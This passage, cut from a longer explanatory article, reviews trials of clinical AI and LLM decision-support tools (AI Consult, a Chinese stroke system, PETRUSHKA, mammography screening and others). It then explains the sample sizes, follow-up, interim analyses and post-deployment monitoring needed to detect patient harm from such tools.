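AI Consult prevented an estimated one treatment error for every 14 visits. Even if the whole difference in how patients felt was real, it would mean only one fewer unwell patient for every 200 visits, so most of the prevented errors would have made no difference that patients could report when called. Some of these errors may have been harmless, and others might have caused problems later. Physicians judged the errors from the notes, which the tool helps clinicians write, so some may also have been faults in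 the notes more than in the care.

### What 14 days can and cannot show about months of treatment

Two weeks is long enough to judge the treatment of many short illnesses. About 60% of the patients in the Kenyan trial had a fever or an infection. If an antibiotic doesn't work or causes an allergic reaction, the patient usually knows within days. A tool that often caused such problems would probably have produced more treatment failures. The trial's results therefore make a large short-term harm unlikely.

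The trial provides very little information about treatments meant to work over months or years. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the analysis (1.5%) were over 55, and the trial excluded people who came for planned wellness visits. The physicians could count a missed diagnosis as a failure, but they were unlikely to hear of one that had not yet made the patient ill.

In the trial, clinicians with the tool classified 50% of the patients they assessed as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.88, from 0.78 to 0.98), a difference that could matter later. The investigators suggest that the LLM had identified some of these patients as already having diabetes, so they were no longer counted as at risk. That may be right, although it would take roughly a hundred such patients to explain the gap. The difference could also be due to chance, since the investigators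 compared many outcomes without correcting for this. Only about one in 20 patients at risk in either group had a diabetes test, so the classification can't have changed much care at the time.

The figures for high blood pressure are less certain but easier to translate into harm. Clinicians with the tool newly diagnosed 132 patients and started treatment in 23 of them, compared with 153 and 36 for clinicians without it. These differences could also be due to chance. But if the tool did cause 13 people to go without treatment, and each had a 2% yearly risk of a heart attack or stroke that treatment would have cut by a quarter (both invented figures), the expected number of extra events would be about 0.65 over ten years and 0.0025 in the first 14 days. At that rate, it would take about 400 such trials to expect one extra event within two weeks.

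A drug that kills people can look acceptable after 14 days. If the deaths in CAST, the trial of heart-rhythm drugs, had been spread evenly over its average follow-up of ten months, two or three patients on the drugs and one on placebo would have died in the first two weeks, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Short follow-up can hide benefits too. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold, but AI Consult prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says that without the prompt, the boy would have gone home. If his cold had then cleared up, his treatment would have been recorded as successful in a phone call on day 14.

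### Trials that followed patients for months

The largest lasting benefit found so far was in stroke care in China. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports a trial of 21,603 patients at 77 hospitals. All had been admitted within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, in which a blockage cuts off blood to part of the brain. At 38 hospitals, doctors had a system that analysed brain scans, classified the cause of the stroke and recommended treatments. The other 39 hospitals gave their usual care.

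The main outcome was a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or a death from vascular disease. Within three months, 320 of 11,054 patients (2.9%) at the hospitals with the system had one, compared with 416 of 10,549 (3.9%) at the others. Within 12 months, the counts were 440 (4.0%) and 576 (5.5%). The gap therefore grew from about 10 events per 1,000 patients at three months to 15 at 12 months. After adjustment, the rate over 12 months was 27% lower with the system (confidence interval 5% to 44%). Bleeding, the main danger of many drugs that prevent strokes, was not significantly more common with the system.

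But there was no significant difference in disability or in deaths from all causes. One physician who rated the paper for other clinicians called the results slightly anomalous for this reason. A plausible explanation is that disability depends largely on the first stroke, which had already happened, while much of the system's advice was about preventing another. Avoiding 15 events per 1,000 patients may also be too small a change to show up in overall disability and death rates.

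Hospitals with the system delivered 91.4% of the recommended care that the trial measured, and the others delivered 89.8%. That difference of 1.6 percentage points seems too small to prevent a quarter of vascular events. The system may have improved something that the quality score didn't capture, such as matching the treatment to the cause of the stroke. Or the two groups of hospitals may have differed from the start, since randomizing 77 hospitals is less likely to produce similar groups than randomizing thousands of individual patients.

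Doctors also knew which group their hospital was in, which could have affected how they treated patients and recorded events. *Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (2023) describes the random assignment of 80 hospitals, but the results include only 77. BMJ Group reports that doctors who had the system were trained to use it, and that the investigators acknowledge that differences in later outpatient care might have affected the findings. The funders included a technology company. The trial therefore gives good evidence that the whole package helped, but not that the AI part did.

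PETRUSHKA is a web-based tool for choosing antidepressants, which can take weeks to work. Many people stop taking them early because of side effects or because the drug doesn't suit them. *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, by Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, reports a trial that randomly assigned 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or to usual care. After eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients in the PETRUSHKA group (17%) had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 in the usual-care group (27%). Side effects led 9% of the PETRUSHKA group to stop, compared with 16% of the usual-care group.

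Symptoms at 24 weeks matter more than whether patients stayed on their drug, because patients can stay on a drug without getting better. On a depression scale from 0 to 27, where higher scores are worse, the PETRUSHKA group averaged 7.1 and the usual-care group 9.2. The adjusted difference was 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.8 to 3.1. The average at the start was 16.6, so the usual-care group also improved a great deal. A clinic that gave everyone the tool and compared scores before and after would have wrongly attributed the whole improvement to the tool.

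This result covers only 129 patients in each group, fewer than half of those who joined. If the missing patients in the PETRUSHKA group were on average about 1.8 points worse than the missing patients in the other group, the benefit would disappear. The real benefit may also be larger, if the people who did worst under usual care were the ones who dropped out. The trial also wasn't double-blind. People who believe a drug was chosen especially for them may feel more hopeful, which could influence how they answer questions about their mood. Cipriani and colleagues say both problems limit the validity of their results.

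The smallest of these trials gave an LLM a more active role. People who have recently left hospital with heart failure usually need several drugs, and someone has to raise the doses gradually while monitoring their blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization* (Navarese, Leader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week pilot with 60 patients at one English hospital. Half had their usual follow-up with doctors or nurses. The other half met every two weeks with research administrators who had no specialist medical knowledge. The administrators entered each patient's symptoms and measurements, and GPT-4 suggested drug changes based on heart-failure guidelines. A cardiologist reviewed every suggestion remotely and could change or reject it.

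At 12 weeks, patients in the LLM group were closer to the recommended treatment for every class of drug than patients receiving usual care. They also had lower levels of a blood marker of heart strain and fewer hospital admissions. Some of this benefit may have come from the frequent visits, because the trial tested the LLM and its visit schedule together. A nurse who followed the guidelines and saw patients every two weeks might have done just as well.

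Navarese and colleagues found no disagreements about safety between the LLM and the cardiologists. That is encouraging, but in a group of 30, a harm that affects one patient in 20 has about a one in five chance of not appearing. The trial also excluded people with advanced kidney disease, who are among the most likely to be harmed by a wrong dose of these drugs. Because a cardiologist checked everything, the results don't apply to an LLM that adjusts drugs on its own.

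### Testing whether a tool is no worse

Some tools are worth having even if patients' health stays the same, because they save time or make up for a shortage of specialists. No trial can prove that two groups have exactly the same results, since some uncertainty always remains. Investigators can instead run a *non-inferiority* trial, in which they decide beforehand how much worse the results with the tool can be and still be acceptable (the margin).

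A tool is non-inferior if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference it makes is above −*m*, where *m* is the margin. The difference is the result with the tool minus the result without it, on a measure where higher is better. With a margin of 5 points, a tool with an interval from −3 to 4 passes, but one with an interval from −8 to 12 fails, even though its average result is better.

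The PROTEUS trial in the UK shows how a tool can fail this test without doing visible harm. Doctors use stress echocardiograms, ultrasound scans of the heart's response to effort, to decide who needs coronary angiography, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The investigators randomly assigned 2,341 patients at 20 centres to have this decision made with or without AI analysis of the scan, and followed them for six months. They used the AUC, with a margin of 0.05, to measure how well the referral decisions separated patients who needed angiography from those who did not.

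The AUC was 0.09 higher with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 0.22 lower to 0.39 higher, far beyond the margin. The estimate was imprecise because few patients had the events it depended on. Doctors referred only 85 people for angiography, and 41 of those not referred had an acute heart problem or died within six months.

Medical Dialogues' *AI for heart scans may benefit decision making for less-experienced clinicians* reports that doctors with AI referred 49 patients, of whom 34 needed it, while doctors without AI referred 36, of whom 27 needed it. Among patients whom doctors should have referred but didn't, 19 in the AI group and 22 in the other group later had an event. Doctors with AI may therefore have found a few more people with serious disease, but they also sent 15 patients, rather than 9, for an unnecessary invasive test. With numbers this small, even that is uncertain.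 The investigators also saw signs of a benefit at centres that perform few of these scans, but a separate trial would have to confirm it.

In the MASAI trial, AI-supported mammography screening passed its non-inferiority test on the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Interval cancers are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. Their rate captures silent errors better than most measures do. A woman with an interval cancer may have spent months believing she was healthy because of her screening result.

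The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard or AI-assisted screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88. The margin for judging AI-assisted screening no worse was 20%, so the upper end of the ratio's confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. AI-assisted screening met this standard, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

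Other results favoured the AI. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result, so radiologists using AI did not find more cancers simply by calling more women back.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, for the same reason that finding more polyps is not. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. That is one more per 1,000, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The two figures cover somewhat different groups of women and both are uncertain, but if they are roughly right, most of the additional cancers would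 not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Only longer follow-up can show how many of them would ever have become dangerous, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that no trial has yet produced results on deaths.

### Whether patients did worse with any of these tools

None of the six trials found that patients' health was significantly worse with the tool.

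| Tool | Outcome | Follow-up | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Consult | Treatment failure | 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% (no significant difference after adjustment) |
| PETRUSHKA | Stopped the antidepressant | 8 weeks | 17% | 27% |
| PETRUSHKA | Average depression score (0 to 27) | 24 weeks | 7.1 | 9.2 (more than half of patients missing) |
| LLM for heart-failure drugs | Hospital admissions | 12 weeks | Fewer | More (60 patients in total) |
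| AI for stress echocardiograms | Missed patients who later had an event | 6 months | 19 | 22 (no significant difference) |
| Chinese stroke system | New vascular event | 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| AI for mammograms | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | Up to 2 years | 1.55 | 1.76 (non-inferior) |

Published trials may make AI tools look better than they are. Of the 34 devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues linked to a registered trial, only 12 had results posted in the registry, and companies sponsored 32 of the trials. A company whose tool disappoints has little reason to publish quickly. Investigators also tend to choose tools they expect to help, and they watch patients more closely than staff in a busy clinic would. For example, the cardiologists in the heart-failure pilot could stop a dangerous dose before the patient took it.

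The benefits also came mostly from tools built for one disease. The stroke system, PETRUSHKA and the heart-failure assistant each dealt with a narrow set of choices and steered doctors towards treatments that earlier research had tested. Most clinicians who consult an LLM use it for a much wider range of patients and questions. Of the tools in these trials, AI Consult comes closest to that use, but its trial had the shortest follow-up.

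## How many patients and months it takes to detect a harm

Bilal Mateen estimated that the Kenyan trial, which had more than 9,000 people, would have needed about 139,000. Estimates like this come from a standard calculation, which a hospital can also use to work out how long a harmful tool could stay in use before anyone could show the harm.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose a health system uses a new tool for half of its patients, chosen at random, and counts how many patients in each half have a serious event, such as a stroke, within 12 months. The number of patients it needs in each group is approximately

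*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

- *p*₁ is the event rate without the tool and *p*₂ the rate with it. The part in square brackets reflects how much the two counts vary by chance.
- *a* depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of finding a difference when the tool makes none. For a rate of 5% in a two-sided test, which looks for both harm and benefit, *a* is 1.96.
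- *b* depends on the *power*, which is the chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real. For 80% power, *b* is 0.84, and for 90% it is 1.28.

Suppose the tool raises the 12-month event rate from 10% to 12%. With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, *n* = 7.84 × 0.1956 ÷ 0.0004, or about 3,830 patients per group. If the health system starts 200 patients a month, half of them with the tool, it needs about 38 months to enrol them and 12 more to see the last outcomes, or roughly 50 months in total. By then, about 460 patients in the tool group have had an event, compared with 383 in the other group, so the tool has harmed about 77 people.

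Even after 50 months, the system has a one in five chance of missing the harm. Raising the chance of detecting it from 80% to 90% would take about 5,130 patients per group and 63 months. Losing contact with 10% of patients would add about four months if the required number of patients is divided by the share likely to stay in the study, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) advise in *Statistical primer*.

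The size of the harm matters most, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

| Event rate without and with the tool | Patients per group | Months until the result | Extra patients harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 14% | 1,030 | 22 | 41 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,830 | 50 | 77 |
| 10% and 11% | 14,700 | 159 | 147 |
| 2% and 2.5% | 13,800 | 150 | 69 |

A tool that adds less risk per patient can therefore injure more people before anyone detects the harm. The extra risk per patient in the third row is half that in the second, but the tool harms almost twice as many people because the comparison takes much longer.

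The 5% false-alarm rate is a convention, and Hickey and colleagues note that the clinical context can justify a different rate. If the health system tested only for harm and accepted a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless tool causes harm, it would need about 2,200 patients per group and 34 months. The higher rate seems reasonable if a false alarm leads to an investigation, but less so if it leads to withdrawing a tool that helps people.

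### Why a quiet pilot proves little

Hospitals often try a tool on a small scale first and are reassured if no patient is harmed. If none of *n* patients is harmed, the *rule of three* puts the upper limit on the true rate of harm at about 3/*n*. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that all *n* patients escape harm is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this formula for more than 30 patients.

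A three-month pilot with 300 patients and no serious reactions is still compatible with a serious reaction rate of 1%. At 100 new patients a month, 12 people a year would have a serious reaction at that rate.

The rule can be even less reassuring for rare events. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 people take for six months without any liver failure. This rules out a rate above one case per 1,000 people a year. But if the normal rate is one per 100,000, the drug could still make liver failure almost 100 times as common.

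Like the Kenyan trial's 14-day follow-up, a short pilot may end before much delayed harm appears. In the worked example, patients join throughout the three-month pilot, so the average patient has been followed for only six weeks when it ends. If events are spread evenly over the year, the hospital should expect about 4.5 events among the 300 patients with the tool, compared with 3.75 without it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. For example, TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a Stanford pilot in which 11 physicians used AI-written summaries of hospital stays for ten weeks. The summaries had low potential for harm, but ten weeks is too short to show whether a missing detail affected anyone's health a year later.

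### Pooling hospitals

Ten health systems like the one in the example could together enrol enough patients in about four months and have an answer after 16 months. If each waited for its own answer, the tool would harm about 770 of the patients they enrolled, rather than 77.

But pooling doesn't shorten the 12-month wait for outcomes. If all ten systems kept using the tool for half of their new patients during that year, another 12,000 people would receive it and about 240 of them would be harmed. The systems could avoid this by pausing the tool for new patients until the results came in, but if the tool turned out to be safe, those patients would have missed any benefit from it.

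Pooling can also hide a local problem. Suppose a coding fault makes the tool raise the event rate by two percentage points at one of the ten systems, and the tool does no harm at the others. Across all ten, the rate rises by only 0.2 points, which would take about 356,000 patients per group to detect. Analysts therefore also need to examine each hospital separately. Simply adding up the hospitals' totals can even reverse the result, as in the example of the two Kenyan clinics.

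The hospitals must also know which patients' care involved the tool. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, many settings have no consistent way to link a safety event to a specific AI system.

### Looking at the results before the end

If a hospital checks its results every month and stops as soon as the difference becomes statistically significant, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. In simulations in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026), checking 20 times without correction raised the false-alarm rate to between 13% and 15%.

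Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. About 41% of the way through, 45 of 143 patients in one group had done well, compared with 29 of 143 in the other, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.042). By the end of the trial, the groups were much larger but still differed by 16 patients, which was no longer significant (*p* = 0.212).

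*Group sequential* methods prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. For five looks, Ciolino and colleagues describe three common sets of thresholds:

- Pocock's method requires *p* below about 0.016 at every look.
- Peto's requires *p* below 0.001 at the first four looks and below 0.05 at the last.
- O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 at the last look.

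*Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found in simulations that adding one early look at the data with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds increased the maximum number of participants by less than 4%.

Hospitals that can't plan in advance when to check their results can use *e-values*, which work like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each patient's result before it arrives, at odds that would be fair if the tool made no difference. In that case, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20, however often the hospital checks. The hospital can therefore raise the alarm when the money reaches $20 and keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

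This flexibility usually reduces statistical power. With 20 scheduled looks, Sokolova and Sokolov found a power of 72.3% for e-values and 86.1% for a group sequential method. E-values did better when the simulated investigators monitored continuously. They also lose power if investigators bet on an effect much larger or smaller than the real one, so investigators should test their betting strategy in simulations beforehand.

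Both methods save less time when outcomes are slow to arrive. In the example, the health system would reach the halfway look, when 1,915 patients in each group have completed 12 months, in month 31. By then, it would already have used the tool for about 3,100 of the planned 3,830 patients. Stopping would spare about 700 people, instead of the 1,900 it would spare if outcomes were known immediately. If this were the only early look, the health system would detect the harm at that point only about one time in five using a strict O'Brien–Fleming threshold.

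Statisticians call patients who have joined a trial but don't yet have a result *pipeline* participants. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that stopped early because removing the clot worked so well. The decision rested on the 174 patients who had completed 90 days, out of 221 who had joined. *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay on the efficiency of two-arm group-sequential* (2023) found that even a small delay can considerably reduce the benefit of analyzing results before a trial ends. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) found that the loss is severe in platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol. This matters for hospitals that hope to compare several AI tools in this way.

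### Early markers, chart reviews and patients without the tool

An early marker can shorten both enrolment and follow-up. Suppose a blood test after three months is abnormal in 30% of patients without the tool and 36% of those with it. The health system would need only about 960 patients per group and could have its answer in 13 months.

But the blood test is a surrogate measure, so it has the weakness that CAST exposed. A worse result is a good reason to investigate a tool, but an unchanged or better result doesn't show that the tool is safe.

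Reviewing patients' charts can find errors without waiting for harm. PSNet, the US government's patient safety website, describes a programme at two large community hospitals that used machine learning and clinicians' reviews to look for safety incidents as they happened. It found ten times as many incidents as reviews of past cases did. By Hickey and colleagues' formula, a random sample of 400 charts is enough to estimate the share with errors to within five percentage points, so reviewers don't have to read every chart.

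But as in the statin example, reviewers can't tell which of the 460 events in the tool group would have happened anyway. So chart review is best for finding wrong advice quickly, and much weaker for showing whether patients are worse off.

A hospital that has already given the tool to everyone can compare its patients with earlier patients or with those at another hospital. All 200 new patients a month would then count towards the tool group, so the health system in the example could have its answer after about 31 months. But without random assignment, an AI tool could look dangerous simply because doctors consulted it mainly about their most difficult patients, a bias that Hammad and colleagues call *confounding by indication*.

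More data won't solve this problem. If patients treated with the tool start out with a risk two percentage points higher, a harmless tool will look like the harmful one in the example, and the evidence against it will grow stronger as more patients are added. Analysts can adjust for recorded differences, but Hammad and colleagues warn that unrecorded ones are especially plausible explanations for small effects. The example's rise from 10% to 12% is one such effect.

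### How model updates restart the count

These calculations assume that the tool stays the same for years. If the developer replaces the model every six months, only 600 patients in the example will receive each version. The health system will then have about a 20% chance of detecting a two-point rise in events for any one version. The last outcomes for the first version will arrive in month 18, when the fourth version comes into use.

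Combining data from different versions would give a larger sample, but it would assume that the versions affect patients in the same way. Zhang (2026) points out in *Same Name, Moving Target* that "GPT-4" referred to several models released at different times. Accuracy on a test of recognizing prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 versions. Zhang notes that results on questions from the US medical licensing exam also shifted.

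Hospitals may not know that a model's version has changed. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that some vendors don't disclose a precise version or promise to keep it stable during a study. It recommends recording the dates of use and keeping copies of the inputs and outputs. A hospital could instead insist on a frozen version, but its patients would miss any improvements and corrections.

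An update doesn't always invalidate all the earlier evidence. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, a paper on AI-generated diets, accepts a partial re-test if the change is isolated and can't affect the clinical decision logic. Changes to the model, its instructions, its sources or its safety rules call for repeating the affected tests. A hospital can run the old and new versions on the same past cases within hours to see where their advice differs. Most of the earlier evidence probably still applies if the advice is identical, but if it differs, only the outcomes of new patients can show whether the new advice is better.

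Comparing each version only with the one before also lets performance decline slowly. If each update is allowed to be half a percentage point worse than its predecessor, four updates can add up to the two-point harm in the example. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this *bio-creep*. In its simulations, comparing each model only with the latest approved one consistently led to models significantly worse than the original. Requiring each model to be acceptable against every earlier approved version controlled the problem.

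### Monitoring the tool while outcomes are still unknown

In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that checks on medical AI are too often manual, sporadic and late. They want hospitals to check in two stages, using formal tests with known error rates.

The first stage tests whether the data differ from those collected before the tool's release. Patients may have become older, a disease may have become more common, or a new treatment may have altered the relationship between symptoms and outcomes. A test for changes in the patients doesn't need outcome data, so it can raise an alarm within weeks. For example, if a laboratory switched to a new test whose results weren't comparable with the old ones, the hospital might discover it before the tool had misjudged many patients.

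The second stage tests whether the tool performs worse. Let *M*₀ be its performance before release, *M*₁ its performance now, and *τ* the largest decline that the hospital would accept. The test compares two hypotheses:

- *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ *τ* (any decline is acceptable)
- *M*₀ − *M*₁ > *τ* (the decline is too large)

A separate test checks whether *M*₁ has fallen below a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues also want hospitals to look for the groups of patients most affected, because an average can hide a decline in one group.

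The second stage needs *labels*, meaning the correct answers or actual outcomes, which can be expensive or arrive late. Dolin and colleagues propose *active labelling*, in which the hospital checks the cases likely to be most informative, such as those where the model's prediction is least certain. The hospital could also use substitutes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90, although they warn that these can be inaccurate or become less reliable over time.

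Active labelling saves a lot of work when an expert has to read a scan to produce a label, but it can't help when the label depends on a stroke that hasn't happened yet. Comparing *M*₀ with *M*₁ detects only deterioration, so a tool that was harmful from its first day could pass if it didn't get worse. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models and don't cover LLMs or the causes of failures. They say hospitals should also track patient outcomes, using other study designs.

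They prefer these tests to three alternatives. Models that keep learning from new data can adapt quickly, but they need frequent labels and make it hard to establish which version did what. Bayesian change-point detection estimates when a change happened, but depends on prior assumptions that are rarely reliable in medicine. Conformal methods make few assumptions about the shape of the data, but require that the order of patients not matter, and in hospitals it often does.

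How quickly monitoring detects a harm also depends on what it measures. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called *CUSUM*, which adds up the differences between expected and observed results and raises an alarm when the total over any recent stretch becomes too large. If a hospital expects 10% of patients to have an event, it can add 0.9 for each patient who has one and subtract 0.1 for each who doesn't. On average, the total stays at zero if the rate is 10%, but rises by about 20 for every 1,000 patients if the rate is 12%.

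Feng and colleagues simulated a tool that predicts readmission within 30 days. Among the methods that accounted for the tool's effect on treatment, checking for overconfident predictions in particular groups of patients detected a fault more reliably than checking average accuracy. Choosing patients' treatment at random sped up detection when the fault concerned the less common treatment, because randomization gave that treatment to more patients, but slowed detection when the fault concerned the more common one.

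These are simulations, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that direct evidence on monitoring tools in live use is still limited.

### The proposal to estimate P(harm)

In *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026) propose monitoring patients' outcomes directly to detect harm that builds up from many small changes in diagnosis, clinicians' behaviour or training. Their measure, P(harm), is calculated for a particular use of a particular model version. It is the estimated probability that a patient whose care involved the AI has an adverse outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen time. Independent reviewers examine the cases, and the estimate accounts for how ill the patients were and other local differences.

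The hospital would choose its estimation method beforehand. It could use the observed rate of bad outcomes, adjusted for patients' risk and reported with a margin of uncertainty. Or it could use a hierarchical statistical model, which supplements the data from clinics with few patients with data from the others.

P(harm) is easy to misread because it includes harm that the AI didn't cause. In the worked example, the 12-month P(harm) for serious events would be about 12% with the tool, but 10 of those percentage points would have occurred without it. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker say that P(harm) doesn't measure the share of harm due to AI unless the hospital also has a valid comparison group. Finding out whether the tool caused the other two points would therefore still take about 3,830 patients in each group.

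Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker suggest monitoring four problems within a hospital or clinic: disagreements between AI and clinicians about complex patients, automation bias, clinicians losing skills or failing to acquire them, and bad advice from consumer chatbots about how urgently to seek care. A fifth, less developed proposal is to monitor failures that affect many institutions at once because they use the same model. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker treat all five as hypotheses to monitor, since much of the evidence comes from past records or invented cases. Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded Massive Bio and AEQUIS AI and holds equity in both.

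## What hospitals and regulators check after a tool is in use

Once a tool is in routine use, a hospital can check whether the software runs, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether patients do better because of it. A computer can do the first check within minutes. The second can take weeks or months because someone has to establish the right answers. The third takes longest because it requires patient outcomes and a comparison with patients treated without the tool. Hospitals mostly do the checks that give quick results, and regulators rely heavily on people reporting problems.

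### How Stanford monitors its tools

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses for predictive models and LLMs. It has three parts:

- *System integrity* covers outages, software errors and changes elsewhere in the hospital's computer systems that affect the tool.
- *Performance* covers whether the tool stays accurate as medical practice and patients' data change.
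- *Impact* covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

Each tool's monitoring plan sets out what to measure, when to review the measurements, who must act if they change, and what that person should do, such as modify or withdraw the tool.

One Stanford tool looks for undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the legs. People with the disease have a higher risk of strokes and, in extreme cases, can lose a limb. The model went live in May 2025 and searches the records of primary care patients (Tsering, 2025, *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*). The patients it selects answer questions about symptoms. If they have any, their doctor gets a notification and can refer them for a test that compares blood pressure in the ankle or toe with pressure in the arm.

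The table gives an example of a check that would answer each question for a tool like this.

| Question | Possible check | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | Whether the model receives new laboratory results every day | The same day |
| Is it accurate? | How many of the selected patients turn out to have the disease | Weeks or months later, after the test |
| Do patients do better? | Whether fewer of them have strokes or amputations than similar patients without the tool | Years later |

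Stanford staff modified the tool's workflow after a review of its impact found that some process measures had missed Stanford's thresholds, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a company's online summary of the framework. More patients then had the recommended work-up. OwnYourAI also reports that, after reviewing a pilot, Stanford expanded its use of an LLM that screens inpatients for hospice care.

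The change to the artery tool was useful because a model can't help patients who never get the test. But the work-up rate is a process measure, so it doesn't show whether the extra patients are better off. Some may now avoid a stroke, while others may take drugs for years without benefit.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals with few resources may struggle with the effort and cost, and that people in a large organization often define success differently. For example, a vascular clinic might welcome more referrals from the artery tool, while the primary care doctors who handle the notifications might think it takes too much time.

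### What other hospitals do

Few hospitals seem to monitor as systematically as Stanford. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after launch in 2024. Most of those that did had no way to continuously detect drift, a gradual change in a tool's data or accuracy. 47.4% of hospitals didn't evaluate accuracy after launch.

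*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found through interviews that most of the institutions it covered used ad hoc methods to monitor their AI tools. A senior informatics officer at a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier nobody there had monitored anything, so they began by checking each tool at least once a year. A physician elsewhere described waiting a while and then comparing a tool's overall performance with its published results.

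A yearly check is better than none, but a fault that begins the day after one can last a year before the next. In the earlier example of a tool that raises patients' risk of a serious event from 10% to 12%, another 1,200 patients would start with the tool in that time, and about 24 of them would be harmed. The next check might still miss the fault if it measured only overall accuracy.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement finds that most organizations rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. It recommends that health systems at least set a schedule, specify which metrics staff must report, and define thresholds that trigger a decision about whether to keep the tool.

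A tool's usage is much easier to measure than its effect on patients' health. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, an LLM that searches and summarizes patients' records at Duke's hospitals. The researchers used Scout's logs to study adoption and demand. They did not re-test its accuracy or study patients' outcomes, which is reasonable for a study of adoption. But if Scout left an old cancer diagnosis out of a summary, the usage log could still show an ordinary completed request.

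*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil, a doctor who founded a health AI company, concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live. The review doesn't establish that, because some of the hospitals may have had arrangements that the researchers didn't mention. The national survey also suggests that more than half of US hospitals do some monitoring.

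Dolin and colleagues cite a review as finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools include a post-deployment surveillance plan. That figure matches a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorized between 1995 and 2023, which found that 9.0% of the public FDA documents contained a prospective study for surveillance after release. A company can have a surveillance plan without publishing it in those documents, so the true share is probably higher. Still, a hospital choosing a device usually can't learn from the FDA's documents how the company will look for harm.

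### Problems that monitoring has caught

Close monitoring can find faults that earlier tests missed. Noori and colleagues developed MedLog, a standard record that a hospital's software creates each time an AI model runs. The record identifies the patient and the model's version and includes the inputs and output. Staff can add the patient's outcome later. Hospitals that kept these records would know which patients' care had involved a tool, and which version of it.

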